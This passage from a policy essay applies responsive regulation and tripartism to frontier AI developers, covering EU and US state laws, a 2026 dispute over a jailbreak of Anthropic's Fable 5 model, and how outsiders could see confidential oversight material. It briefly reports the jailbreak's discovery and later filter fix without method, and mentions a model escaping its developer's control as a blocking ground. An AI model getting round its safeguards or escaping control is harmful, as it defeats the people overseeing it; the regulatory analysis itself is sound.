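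Critics also object that these suits can undermine sensible bargains between regulators and polluters. In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court gave the example of a regulator that agrees not to seek a penalty if a polluter installs unusually effective and expensive equipment. Polluters would have much less reason to accept such an offer if a citizen could sue for the same penalty months or years later. Partly for this reason, the Court ruled that citizens could not sue under the Clean Water Act over violations wholly in the past.

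The law gives a regulator's settlement with a firm more protection from citizen suits if it is made in court, where a judge can examine it, than if officials and managers agree on it privately. Responsive regulation offers firms much of its benefit through private flexibility, so citizen suits somewhat weaken their reason to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite would address this by including the outside group in the original negotiation. But American law gives environmental groups no general right to take part in those talks, and in the *Laidlaw* case the company and the state settled without Friends of the Earth.

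These cases show what a determined group can do in court. But to learn how often citizen suits make companies pollute less, researchers would need to compare companies that faced the threat of a suit with similar companies that did not.

### Arrangements that combine the three rights

None of the American arrangements gives an outside group exactly the powers that tripartism requires.

| Outsider | Information | Seat in negotiations | Power to enforce |
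|---|---|---|---|
| California safety committees | What members learn on site | Weekly meetings with managers | Can call in a state inspector |
| Coal miners' unions | What they learn from inspections, including their own | Meetings before and after federal inspections | Can stop work in dangerous sections, under a contract |
| Consumer advocates | Everything the company files, including secrets | Hearings, and sometimes settlement talks | Can appeal to the courts |
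| Environmental groups | The company's public pollution reports | No general right | Can sue the polluter |

Consumer advocates come closest to the role that tripartism gives outside groups. They have access to the same information as the commission, take part in its hearings, and can appeal its decisions. In Pennsylvania, the advocate Sonny Popowsky lost before the commission over whether customers had to pay for certain construction costs. He won in the state supreme court and then successfully defended the result in the US Supreme Court. But asking a court to correct the commission is a narrower power than prosecuting a company, as a regulator can. Most advocates are also public officials, not independent groups with members.

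The Australian workplace safety reforms came close to granting all three rights. But a study by Carson and Henenberg, which Ayres and Braithwaite cite, suggested that most elected safety representatives would not take enforcement action against their own employer. On that evidence, granting people these rights does not make them willing to use them.

### What outsiders need

Funding matters most when the other side can afford to keep arguing. According to NCEP's *Consumer Advocates Mini Guide* (2022), some advocates depend on state budgets, while others receive a levy on utilities, membership dues, grants or payments for taking part in cases. Five states have no advocate. Public funding exposes advocates to political risk. In 2013, Connecticut officials proposed auctioning more than 800,000 household electricity accounts to private suppliers, which could have raised as much as $100 million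 for the state. Katz, then the state's consumer advocate, opposed the plan because it might harm consumers, although she knew that this put her office at risk. Advocates told Katz and Schneider that they felt freer to take unpopular positions if nobody could dismiss them without cause.

Outside groups also need technical help, and they need more of it as an industry changes. An official in the Massachusetts advocate's office listed 37 subjects her staff were following, about 22 of which had emerged in the previous 15 or 20 years. Small offices cope by hiring consultants and sharing training with other states. The Illinois board's success depended on an expert who could challenge the company's calculation, and the Indonesian auditors had engineering skills that most villagers lacked.

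Outside groups work better when the people they represent want roughly the same thing and are likely to stay together. Miners share an interest in safety, but the share of mines in Morantz's study that the union represented fell from 18.4 percent in 1993 to 8.9 percent in 2010. Electricity customers have become harder to represent because households with solar panels want generous payment for the power they send to the grid, and households without panels may have to cover part of the cost. Some advocates respond by concentrating on poorer customers, who have no one else to represent them.

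People also have to be able to notice or measure the harm. Miners can see a weak roof, and environmental groups can compare a factory's reported discharges with its permit. The Indonesian villagers protected wages better than gravel because missing wages were easier to notice. When ordinary people cannot observe the harm, an outside group depends on the company's records or on tests by people the group can trust.

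### Weakness and zealotry

Outside groups seem to have failed more often because they were too weak than because they punished firms that cooperate, which was Ayres and Braithwaite's main worry. The workers in California deferred to managers, the safety representatives would not prosecute their employers, and the villagers could not check materials. Even the consumer advocates, who had lawyers and legal rights, struggled to keep up with the companies.

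The evidence for zealotry is thinner. Scholz found that enforcement did less to prevent injuries in states where workers filed more complaints, but Ayres and Braithwaite point out that poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. Citizen suits are a better reason for concern, because a group can sometimes sue over a violation that a regulator had good reason to treat gently. The groups that bring these suits usually have no seat in the negotiations, and Ayres and Braithwaite expected groups to be most aggressive in that position.

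Consumer advocates have a permanent role, and many now spend more time negotiating and less time fighting in hearings. Katz and Schneider say that an "us-versus-them" attitude no longer works for advocates. This shift fits the prediction that including groups makes them more moderate, though Katz and Schneider attribute it mainly to growth in the number of issues and of places where policy is made. Advocates are also restrained by being public officials, and unions by having jobs to protect. A campaign group with neither restraint might behave differently with the same powers.

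The comparison probably understates how often outside groups are too weak. Researchers can learn about groups that sue too often from court records and angry companies, but they have little evidence about groups that never formed or that gave up because they could not afford an expert.

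## Whether governments can escalate against frontier AI developers

An outside group can press a regulator to get tougher with a firm only if the regulator has tougher measures available. Tit-for-tat also requires the regulator and the firm to expect to deal with each other again. Inspectors of nursing homes or paper mills could usually count on both conditions, but those who oversee frontier AI developers often cannot. The position differs considerably between Europe, the American states and the US federal government.

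### Sanctions in current law

Some legal scholars have applied the idea of a pyramid to AI. Lobel (2025), in *The AI Regulatory Pyramid*, arranges the tools for governing AI from softer to harder and from collaborative to adversarial, and urges regulators to consider all of them. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of ways to regulate a whole industry more than their enforcement pyramid. The European Union's AI Act is often drawn as a pyramid too, with banned uses at the top, but that pyramid ranks uses of AI by risk, regardless of how a company behaves. Whether a government can escalate against a particular developer depends on the sanctions in each law.

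The AI Act comes closest to the escalation Ayres and Braithwaite wanted. The European Commission's AI Office can begin with a "structured dialogue" with the developer of a general-purpose model. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model (either itself or through independent experts), and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also fine the developer, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice, and as the most severe step it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

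| Law | Gentler measures | Largest fine | Express power to withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Dialogue, demands for documents, evaluations, requests for safety measures | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None |

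Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

The state fines are tiny for companies of this size. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the largest European fine is $600 million, while California's largest fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005 percent of revenue. If skipping a safety test let the company release a model a week early and earn an extra $10 million, the Californian fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. A public lawsuit by the state's attorney general might be a stronger deterrent, because customers and investors would hear about it.

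The Commission has had its enforcement powers over these models only since August 2, 2026, so developers have had little time to learn how willing it is to use them. Before that it had to rely on persuasion, which sometimes worked. PPC Land reports that on June 1 the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities had alarmed European and American officials.

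### Safety frameworks as self-regulation

California requires large developers to write and publish frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A developer that violates its own framework breaks the law. This is close to enforced self-regulation, except that no public body has to approve the framework first. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, such as the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, but lets the developer decide how strict to be.

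New York's law has the same gap. When frameworks don't need approval, a company takes on more legal risk by making demanding, precise promises than by promising little. A Californian developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days. Annual audits in Illinois should make it harder for companies to ignore their frameworks, but a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

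In the EU, developers that sign the Commission's code of practice send their frameworks to the AI Office, which does not have to approve them before a model's release. But Ayres and Braithwaite might recognise one provision of the AI Act. If a developer in a structured dialogue offers to take particular measures against a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. The developer still writes the rule, but the Commission has to accept it before it replaces further action.

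The laws also leave out most features of the internal compliance group that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. California protects certain employees who report dangers and makes large developers give them an anonymous way to do so, but it does not require safety staff to tell the regulator when management overrules them.

### The American episode of June 2026

Congress has passed no comparable law, but in June 2026 the federal government used a harsher sanction than any of these states can impose. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner notes that the government has not published its framework for testing models, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

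The framework comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that President Trump signed on June 2. The director of the National Security Agency decides, partly from a classified test of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to Lawfare, an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and critics had feared that a voluntary review would become a licence requirement. The final order states that it does not authorise such a requirement. Within days OpenAI said it would take part, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right".

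On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department told the company to block every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

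The two sides disagree about what had gone wrong, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, or a way round Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused, and that the administration imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models could find.

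Anthropic later tested this, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tried could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic was defending its own product, and these tests do not settle whether it refused a reasonable request. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases, although the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

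The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Alongside closer relations, and perhaps in return for them, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to major new models, staff to work with its evaluators and a large amount of computing power for its tests.

Officials meanwhile asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* adds that the administration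 was to approve customers case by case, using criteria that remained unclear. The White House cleared a wide launch in early July, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default.

### A big gun without middle steps

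If Sacks is right, the government behaved much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. In under three weeks, it made a request, punished a refusal and returned to cooperation once the company had fixed the problem. Other developers could see that the government was prepared to use a very severe power. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner for the Center for American Progress, expresses confidence that OpenAI took note. That is plausible, but OpenAI had promised early access to its models before the government acted against Anthropic, so fear cannot explain all of its cooperation.

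If Anthropic is right, the government punished a company that had been cooperating. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with American and British officials. In Scholz's pollution example, being punished while cooperating is the worst outcome for the firm, and it gives the firm reason to stop cooperating. Nobody outside the dispute has enough evidence to be confident which of the two accounts is right.

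The action falls short of a benign big gun even if the government was right about the facts. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the law to specify which offences can lead to the most severe penalties, but the legal basis for this action was doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Export rules have also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. People who use Fable 5 over the internet receive its answers without getting access to its weights, the numbers that make up the model.

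Commerce could reply that a rival can learn a lot about a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay argues that this reply fits poorly with how the rules treat ordinary software, and calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". A legal technology company sued over the order on June 23. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision beforehand and that the law did not require them to.

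The government also had no established sanction between a request and a ban. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that so drastic a threat would be credible. The June action shows that a government may carry one out, but by Anthropic's count the order withdrew a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. A developer might therefore doubt that the government would impose another ban over a smaller breach.

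Officials did improvise a milder measure for GPT-5.6, a release limited to approved partners. This lets a company earn some money and lets defenders use the model while testing continues. The partial return of Mythos 5 four days before the controls ended was a similar intermediate step, this time in easing restrictions. Such measures could become the middle of a proper enforcement pyramid if Congress gave some agency the power to order them and let companies appeal. At present they depend on a company's agreement, which it gives knowing what happened to Anthropic.

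Officials would also need a way to match their response to the severity of the problem. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. The scale could stop the government from treating a minor jailbreak as an emergency. But the companies writing it are the ones that would face the sanctions, so like INPO, the nuclear industry's inspectorate, it will need the backing of a public regulator that can disagree with the industry.

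Whether the threat of severe punishment encourages companies to comply depends on when the government carries it out. The Defense Department had been trying since February to brand Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. A company that believes its punishment depends on its political standing has less reason to comply, because it can't expect good behaviour to protect it.

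Companies also need to know what counts as good behaviour. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework, which officials showed to selected companies in August, does not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk. Firms that were not briefed may stay out because they know too little about it, according to Semafor, and in November the administration was still refusing to release key documents. Objections come from across the political spectrum. Conner writes for a progressive think tank, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argues that keeping the framework secret violates the rule of law. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, warned in early June, before the action against Anthropic, that the president's order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

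The settlement also carries a risk of capture. The government now expects staff, computing power and testing tools from a company it has just punished, and Anthropic has offered to contribute tests that officials can apply to its competitors. This help may be the quickest way for officials to learn, but it creates the kind of close dependence that led Ayres and Braithwaite to want a third party involved.

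### Anthropic's draft bill

Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found "unacceptable risks", with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would give the government a clearer but narrow power to block models.

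Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

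Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress, and arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Hashim thinks the company's business interests appear to have won out over its concern for safety. Anthropic defended its proposals as "sensible policies". The draft would also override some state AI laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the criticism, the company said the wording of this provision was not precise enough and that it would revise it.

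The draft's figures of 50 people and $1 billion resemble those in California's SB 53, which uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a developer has to plan for. The draft uses them to define when the government may step in, and it also requires the risk to be imminent. The imminence requirement could matter more than either number. A model might give useful help with a biological weapon for months before anyone tried to build one, and until then a government lawyer might struggle to show a judge that an attack was near.

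The best part of Anthropic's draft is the independent decision-maker, which could be kept even if the government were allowed to act before disaster is close. Supporters of a high threshold can point to June, when the government withdrew a widely used product over evidence that it did not publish, but a judge, written reasons and a right of appeal would protect a developer from arbitrary decisions under a lower threshold too. The AI Act sets a lower threshold by letting the Commission ask for measures to reduce a risk when an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", which need not involve imminent harm.

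### Whether the game repeats

Cooperation also depends on how much the regulator and the firm value their future dealings. In Scholz's pollution example, it is stable only if the discount factor *w* is at least 1/2 for both sides. Frontier AI looks likely to meet this condition, because there are few developers and they release models often. When Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models in June, it included three successive versions of its Opus model and two models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

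Suppose a developer releases a model every three months and each release is a round. Scholz's yearly discount factor of 0.8 is equivalent to about 0.95 over three months (0.8^¼). The developer would then do better to cheat only if it put the chance of another round below about 53 percent (0.5/0.95), compared with about 63 percent for yearly rounds. The payoffs are those of a polluting factory, so the numbers for AI would differ, but shorter rounds would still favour cooperation.

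Racing between developers makes cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose that evading the rules also lets a firm release a product before its rival, which raises its gain in the pollution example from $1 million to $1.5 million. The later loss is still $2 million, so cooperation needs a *w* of at least 1.5/2, or 0.75. The chance of another round then has to be at least 79 percent. If the gain reaches $2 million, no *w* below 1 is enough. A developer that expects one company to take a decisive lead soon may also treat the next release as the last round that matters.

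Slow detection does similar damage. A regulator may take two years to learn that a company hid a worrying test result, and by then several newer models will be in use. Over two years, Scholz's discount falls to 0.64 even if the two sides are certain to meet again, which is still above 1/2 but below the 0.75 that the racing company needs.

American politics makes another round with the same rules less likely. President Biden issued an order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Seventeen months later, Trump signed an order that revived early government access to new models, but on a voluntary basis. A company that cheated in late 2024 could reasonably have expected the rules to disappear before anyone enforced them. According to Lawfare, the White House's AI policy also depended heavily on personalities. Officials have their own *w* too, because someone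 who expects to leave office soon has less to gain from a reputation for treating cooperative companies fairly.

Having several regulators helps governments escalate. A developer that sells its models worldwide will still have to deal with the European Commission and California's attorney general after a change of US president. This is roughly what Braithwaite meant by networked escalation. A federal law that overrode state laws would remove some of that pressure, so it would need to be stronger than the laws it replaced to compensate.

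### When one failure is too many

The usual defence of tit-for-tat, that a cheat can exploit it only once, is weak if once is enough to cause a catastrophe. A river may recover from a year of extra pollution, and the regulator can be stricter the next year. But fining a company whose model helped to start a deadly epidemic would not undo the epidemic.

Frequent releases make this worse, though they also encourage cooperation. Suppose a careless release has a 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster. Across fifty such releases, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. A regulator that plans to learn from each round may therefore face an irreversible disaster before the rounds are over.

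Some releases are irreversible. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the model ran on computers that the company or its partners controlled. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. The developer then loses control of the model (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), and a ban on further distribution would not recover the copies. Yet Axios reports that the White House framework leaves out open models, so it offers no early review of the releases that a government is least able to reverse.

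Supporters of responsive regulation can reply that a regulator does not have to start with persuasion in every case. Medicines agencies require evidence before a drug goes on sale, but can still be flexible with a manufacturer about a late report or a fault in its records. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves made a similar exception for dust in coal mines. A government could require developers to pass a check for a few intolerable dangers before release, and use the enforcement pyramid for everything else. I think this reply largely succeeds, but it changes the theory's advice for the cases that worry people most.

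 The regulator would no longer trust a developer first and respond afterwards.

The June order already has the outline of such a check. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that the order's government benchmark could support a mandatory system, even though the order rules one out. But the benchmark covers only hacking, so a model could pass and still be dangerous in other ways. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) adds that the scheme will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks.

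Mandatory checks have drawbacks too. OpenAI complained that limited releases keep the best tools from cyber defenders and others. American courts might also treat a licence requirement for publishing a model's weights as a restriction on speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system.

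A check before release also comes too late for dangers that arise while a company uses a new model internally. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state's emergency office. But the developer carries out the assessment itself, and no official has to approve it before internal use continues.

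## Whether outside groups can be let into confidential AI oversight

The summaries of internal risk that developers send to California's emergency office are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their assessments, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Lawmakers also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so the state may never learn of near misses.

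Tripartism would give a public-interest group access to all the information the regulator has, a seat in the regulator's negotiations with firms, and the same enforcement rights as the regulator. As of December 2026, no outside group has all three rights over a frontier AI developer.

### What the public can read

The most useful public documents are the ones developers have to write about themselves. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a summary of their risk assessments for each new model, and to say how far third-party evaluators took part (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's law has almost the same wording (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

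| Rules | What anyone can read | What mainly officials see |
|---|---|---|
| California | Frameworks, reports on new models, yearly incident figures without names | Incident reports, internal-risk summaries, employees' reports |
| New York (from 2027) | Much the same, with a yearly report from 2028 | Incident reports, internal-risk summaries |
| Illinois (in stages from 2027) | Frameworks, reports on new models, redacted audits | Incident reports, internal-risk summaries |
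| EU | The code of practice, summaries of training data, summaries of some frameworks | Full frameworks and model reports, incident reports, technical documents |
| US federal framework | The president's order and general descriptions | The framework itself and the list of approved partners |

The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information from developers. Companies that signed the code of practice send the AI Office their full frameworks and a report on each of their most capable models. They have to publish only summaries, and only where publishing them would help to assess or reduce a serious risk.

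A campaign group could compare a developer's framework with its report on a new model and notice that the company had skipped a test it promised to run. Environmental groups do something similar when they compare a factory's discharges with its permit. The factory has to publish its figures, but an AI developer can redact whatever it thinks is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Laws in California and New York require the developer to describe what it removed and why, and to keep the original for five years. Neither law gives outsiders a procedure for challenging redactions like the one available to parties in an Oregon utility case.

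### The American testing framework

The federal government has disclosed much less. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the government finished its framework for testing models in August but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The non-profit Protect Democracy asked for the documents on August 7 and sued on September 1. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) objects in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that officials are choosing which companies can release their products, and to which customers, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts.

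The government released 132 pages in September, which revealed the framework only "very partly", as Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, put it. It also reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government nevertheless went on to withhold the key documents. Its letter of October 30, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises, listed 30 records and refused to release any part of them:

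- The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government withheld it partly on national security grounds.
- Twenty-eight messages told developers which trusted partners could use a model before its release. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists.
- A draft executive order included discussion of the government's legal authority. The government withheld it to protect presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.

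The case for secrecy is strongest for the list of partners, because anyone who wanted to steal or misuse an unreleased model would want to know who has it, and weakest for the legal basis. The government did not claim that releasing the draft order would endanger national security. Officials need frank legal advice, but they could name the law they are relying on without publishing that advice.

The framework itself is a harder case, since it may describe a classified test. But officials have already shown it to selected companies while keeping it from the public. The EU publishes its code of practice in full. The framework's seven pages of rules very likely contain something the public could safely read, such as a deadline or a way to appeal. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

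Even a successful request may come too late to be useful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of federal freedom of information requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. A developer that releases a model every three months would release one or two in that time.

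### Who has a seat

Outsiders helped write the EU's code of practice. Nearly a thousand participants joined the process in 2024, including companies, academics and campaign groups. Independent experts led the drafting and published several versions for comment before the final code appeared in July 2025. Developers also had separate workshops with the drafters, and some campaigners complained that this gave them privileged access.

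That open process produced the rules, but the AI Office applies them in private. If it begins a structured dialogue with a developer about a dangerous model, no consumer group or union has a right to attend, even though Ayres and Braithwaite designed tripartism for this stage.

Testing agreements between governments and developers have been private from the start. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models under voluntary arrangements. The two institutes have published some joint results, so the public learns something about the models, but much less about what officials asked a company to change and whether the company did so.

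In the dispute over Fable 5 in June, an outside representative who had attended the talks could have told the public whether the government's request was reasonable and whether Anthropic had refused it. Without one, people had to choose between the government's account and Anthropic's, and both had reputations to protect.

Legislators can reserve seats for outsiders. SB 53 sets up a fourteen-member group to plan a public computing cluster, with three seats for representatives of labour organisations and three for stakeholders such as consumer advocates. The group depends on state funding and has no role in enforcing the safety rules.

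Developers have run their own consultations. Anthropic recruited about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models, and Meta has tried citizens' assemblies. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that the company usually decides what can be discussed and what to do with the answers. They argue that people also need ways to challenge a company's decisions, which requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and information that does not come from the company.

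*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* argues that everyone with a stake in AI should help govern it, because AI will affect everyone. This suits public decisions, such as the drafting of the EU's code, but would be hard to do with confidential evidence. If each person in a meeting has a 1 percent chance of leaking what they hear, the chance of a leak is about 3 percent with three people and 63 percent with a hundred. Tripartism, by contrast, requires only one group that is able and willing to object.

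### Who can sue

Campaign groups cannot sue developers under the state safety laws. In California, only the attorney general can seek a penalty. New York also leaves penalties to its attorney general, and its law expressly states that it creates no private right to sue. Illinois has the same arrangement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

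Members of the public in California and New York can report a serious incident, but the state is free to ignore their reports. Under these laws, officials "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review reports from the public.

In the EU, the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. An expert panel can formally alert the Commission's AI Office to a danger, and a company that builds its own product on a developer's model can complain to the Office. Such a company resembles the flour millers whom Ayres and Braithwaite considered as watchdogs, since it knows the model and suffers if the model is bad. But it may depend on the developer for its business and so be reluctant to complain. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act that harm consumers, but it is unclear whether they could use these actions to enforce a developer's duty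 to prevent catastrophes.

Having several public enforcers partly makes up for this, because a developer that has won over one attorney general will still face two others with very similar laws. New York and California also let officials share incident reports with other parts of government. But each enforcer is a public office with limited money and many other duties, and a campaign group that thinks all three have been too lenient can only complain.

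### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

To judge whether a regulator has been too lenient, a public-interest group needs the test results, the developer's explanation of them and the regulator's reply. It does not need the model's weights, which should stay on guarded computers because a stolen copy cannot be taken back. It could also do without most of the details of how the company guards the weights.

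Some test results are dangerous in themselves. An evaluation of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may produce answers that would help them do it. A description of a jailbreak is dangerous until the company fixes the jailbreak, while a good recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous indefinitely.

Trade secrets are harder to share in AI oversight than in electricity regulation. A utility with a local monopoly loses little if its pricing model leaks, but an AI developer's leaked training methods could save a competitor months of work. An advocate's technical consultant might also work for one of those competitors. Officials can normally share classified material only with people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work.

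The need for confidentiality does not justify hiding the fact that managers overruled their safety staff, or that an official accepted a weak excuse for a missing test. There is a reason to withhold information that an attacker or competitor could use, but not information that only a critic could use. One page may contain both kinds, however, and the person who redacts it is often the one it would embarrass. A judge or other independent reader could compare the original with the published version. This would be an easy improvement to the state laws because developers already have to keep the originals.

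### Ways to let outsiders in

There are several ways to give outsiders access to confidential material, and most of them supply only part of one right.

| Remedy | Information | Seat in negotiations | Right to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-cleared advocate | Potentially everything, but cannot pass it on | If the law grants one | If the law grants it |
| Protective order | Evidence in a particular case | A place at the hearing | None by itself |
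| Secure reading room | Documents to read but not take away | None | None |
| Redacted summary | Part of the evidence, for everyone | None | None |
| Whistleblower channel | What an employee knows, usually for officials only | None | Only over retaliation against the employee |
| Protected researcher access | What researchers can find by testing the model | None | None |

Protective orders have worked for utility advocates because a price review is a formal case, with parties and a commission that acts like a judge. State AI laws provide no such hearing before a developer releases a model, so an advocate has no case to join. If Congress let a judge decide whether to block a model, as Anthropic's draft bill proposes, it could also let a public advocate take part and see the commercial evidence under a protective order.

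Illinois will use something like a reading room from 2028. Auditors will see unredacted documents, but the developer can require them to read on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. Auditors must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, so these limits should not prevent it, though checking a long set of test logs from memory would be difficult. Latham & Watkins notes that the developer then sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor, whom the developer chooses and pays, may therefore see evidence that the attorney general does not. According to BillTrack50, the act also exempts some information from freedom-of-information requests.

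Whistleblowers can reveal what a developer left out of its reports. California protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

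These protections do not cover an employee who takes the evidence to a campaign group instead. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill's protections, which could exclude an outside tester the developer has hired. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so staff there must rely on general employment law. EU rules go further and can protect someone who goes public, for example when officials have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent.

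Researchers can test a public model without confidential documents, but they need to know that the developer will not close their accounts or sue them. Companies that signed the EU's code have agreed not to retaliate against qualified evaluators who test in good faith. Such testing can expose a weak safeguard after release, but it cannot show what the company knew beforehand or what it is doing with an unreleased model.

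Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, would go beyond all of these and place third-party evaluators permanently inside the developers, where they could read internal messages, examine logs and question executives. Developers now decide whether to let evaluators in, and Leicht complains that those invited to investigate a recent incident had only six days. Under his plan the evaluators would report to the government, which would decide what to do. This would give a regulator that wants to act the facts it lacks, but it would do little about the problem tripartism is meant to solve, which is a regulator that is unwilling to act on what it already knows.

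### The advocate nobody can check

A security-cleared advocate could have all three rights. Britain already uses special advocates in some national security cases. They see secret evidence and argue for a person who is not allowed to see it, but once they have read it, they generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission. An advocate in AI oversight could similarly read classified test results and argue with officials on behalf of consumers or workers.

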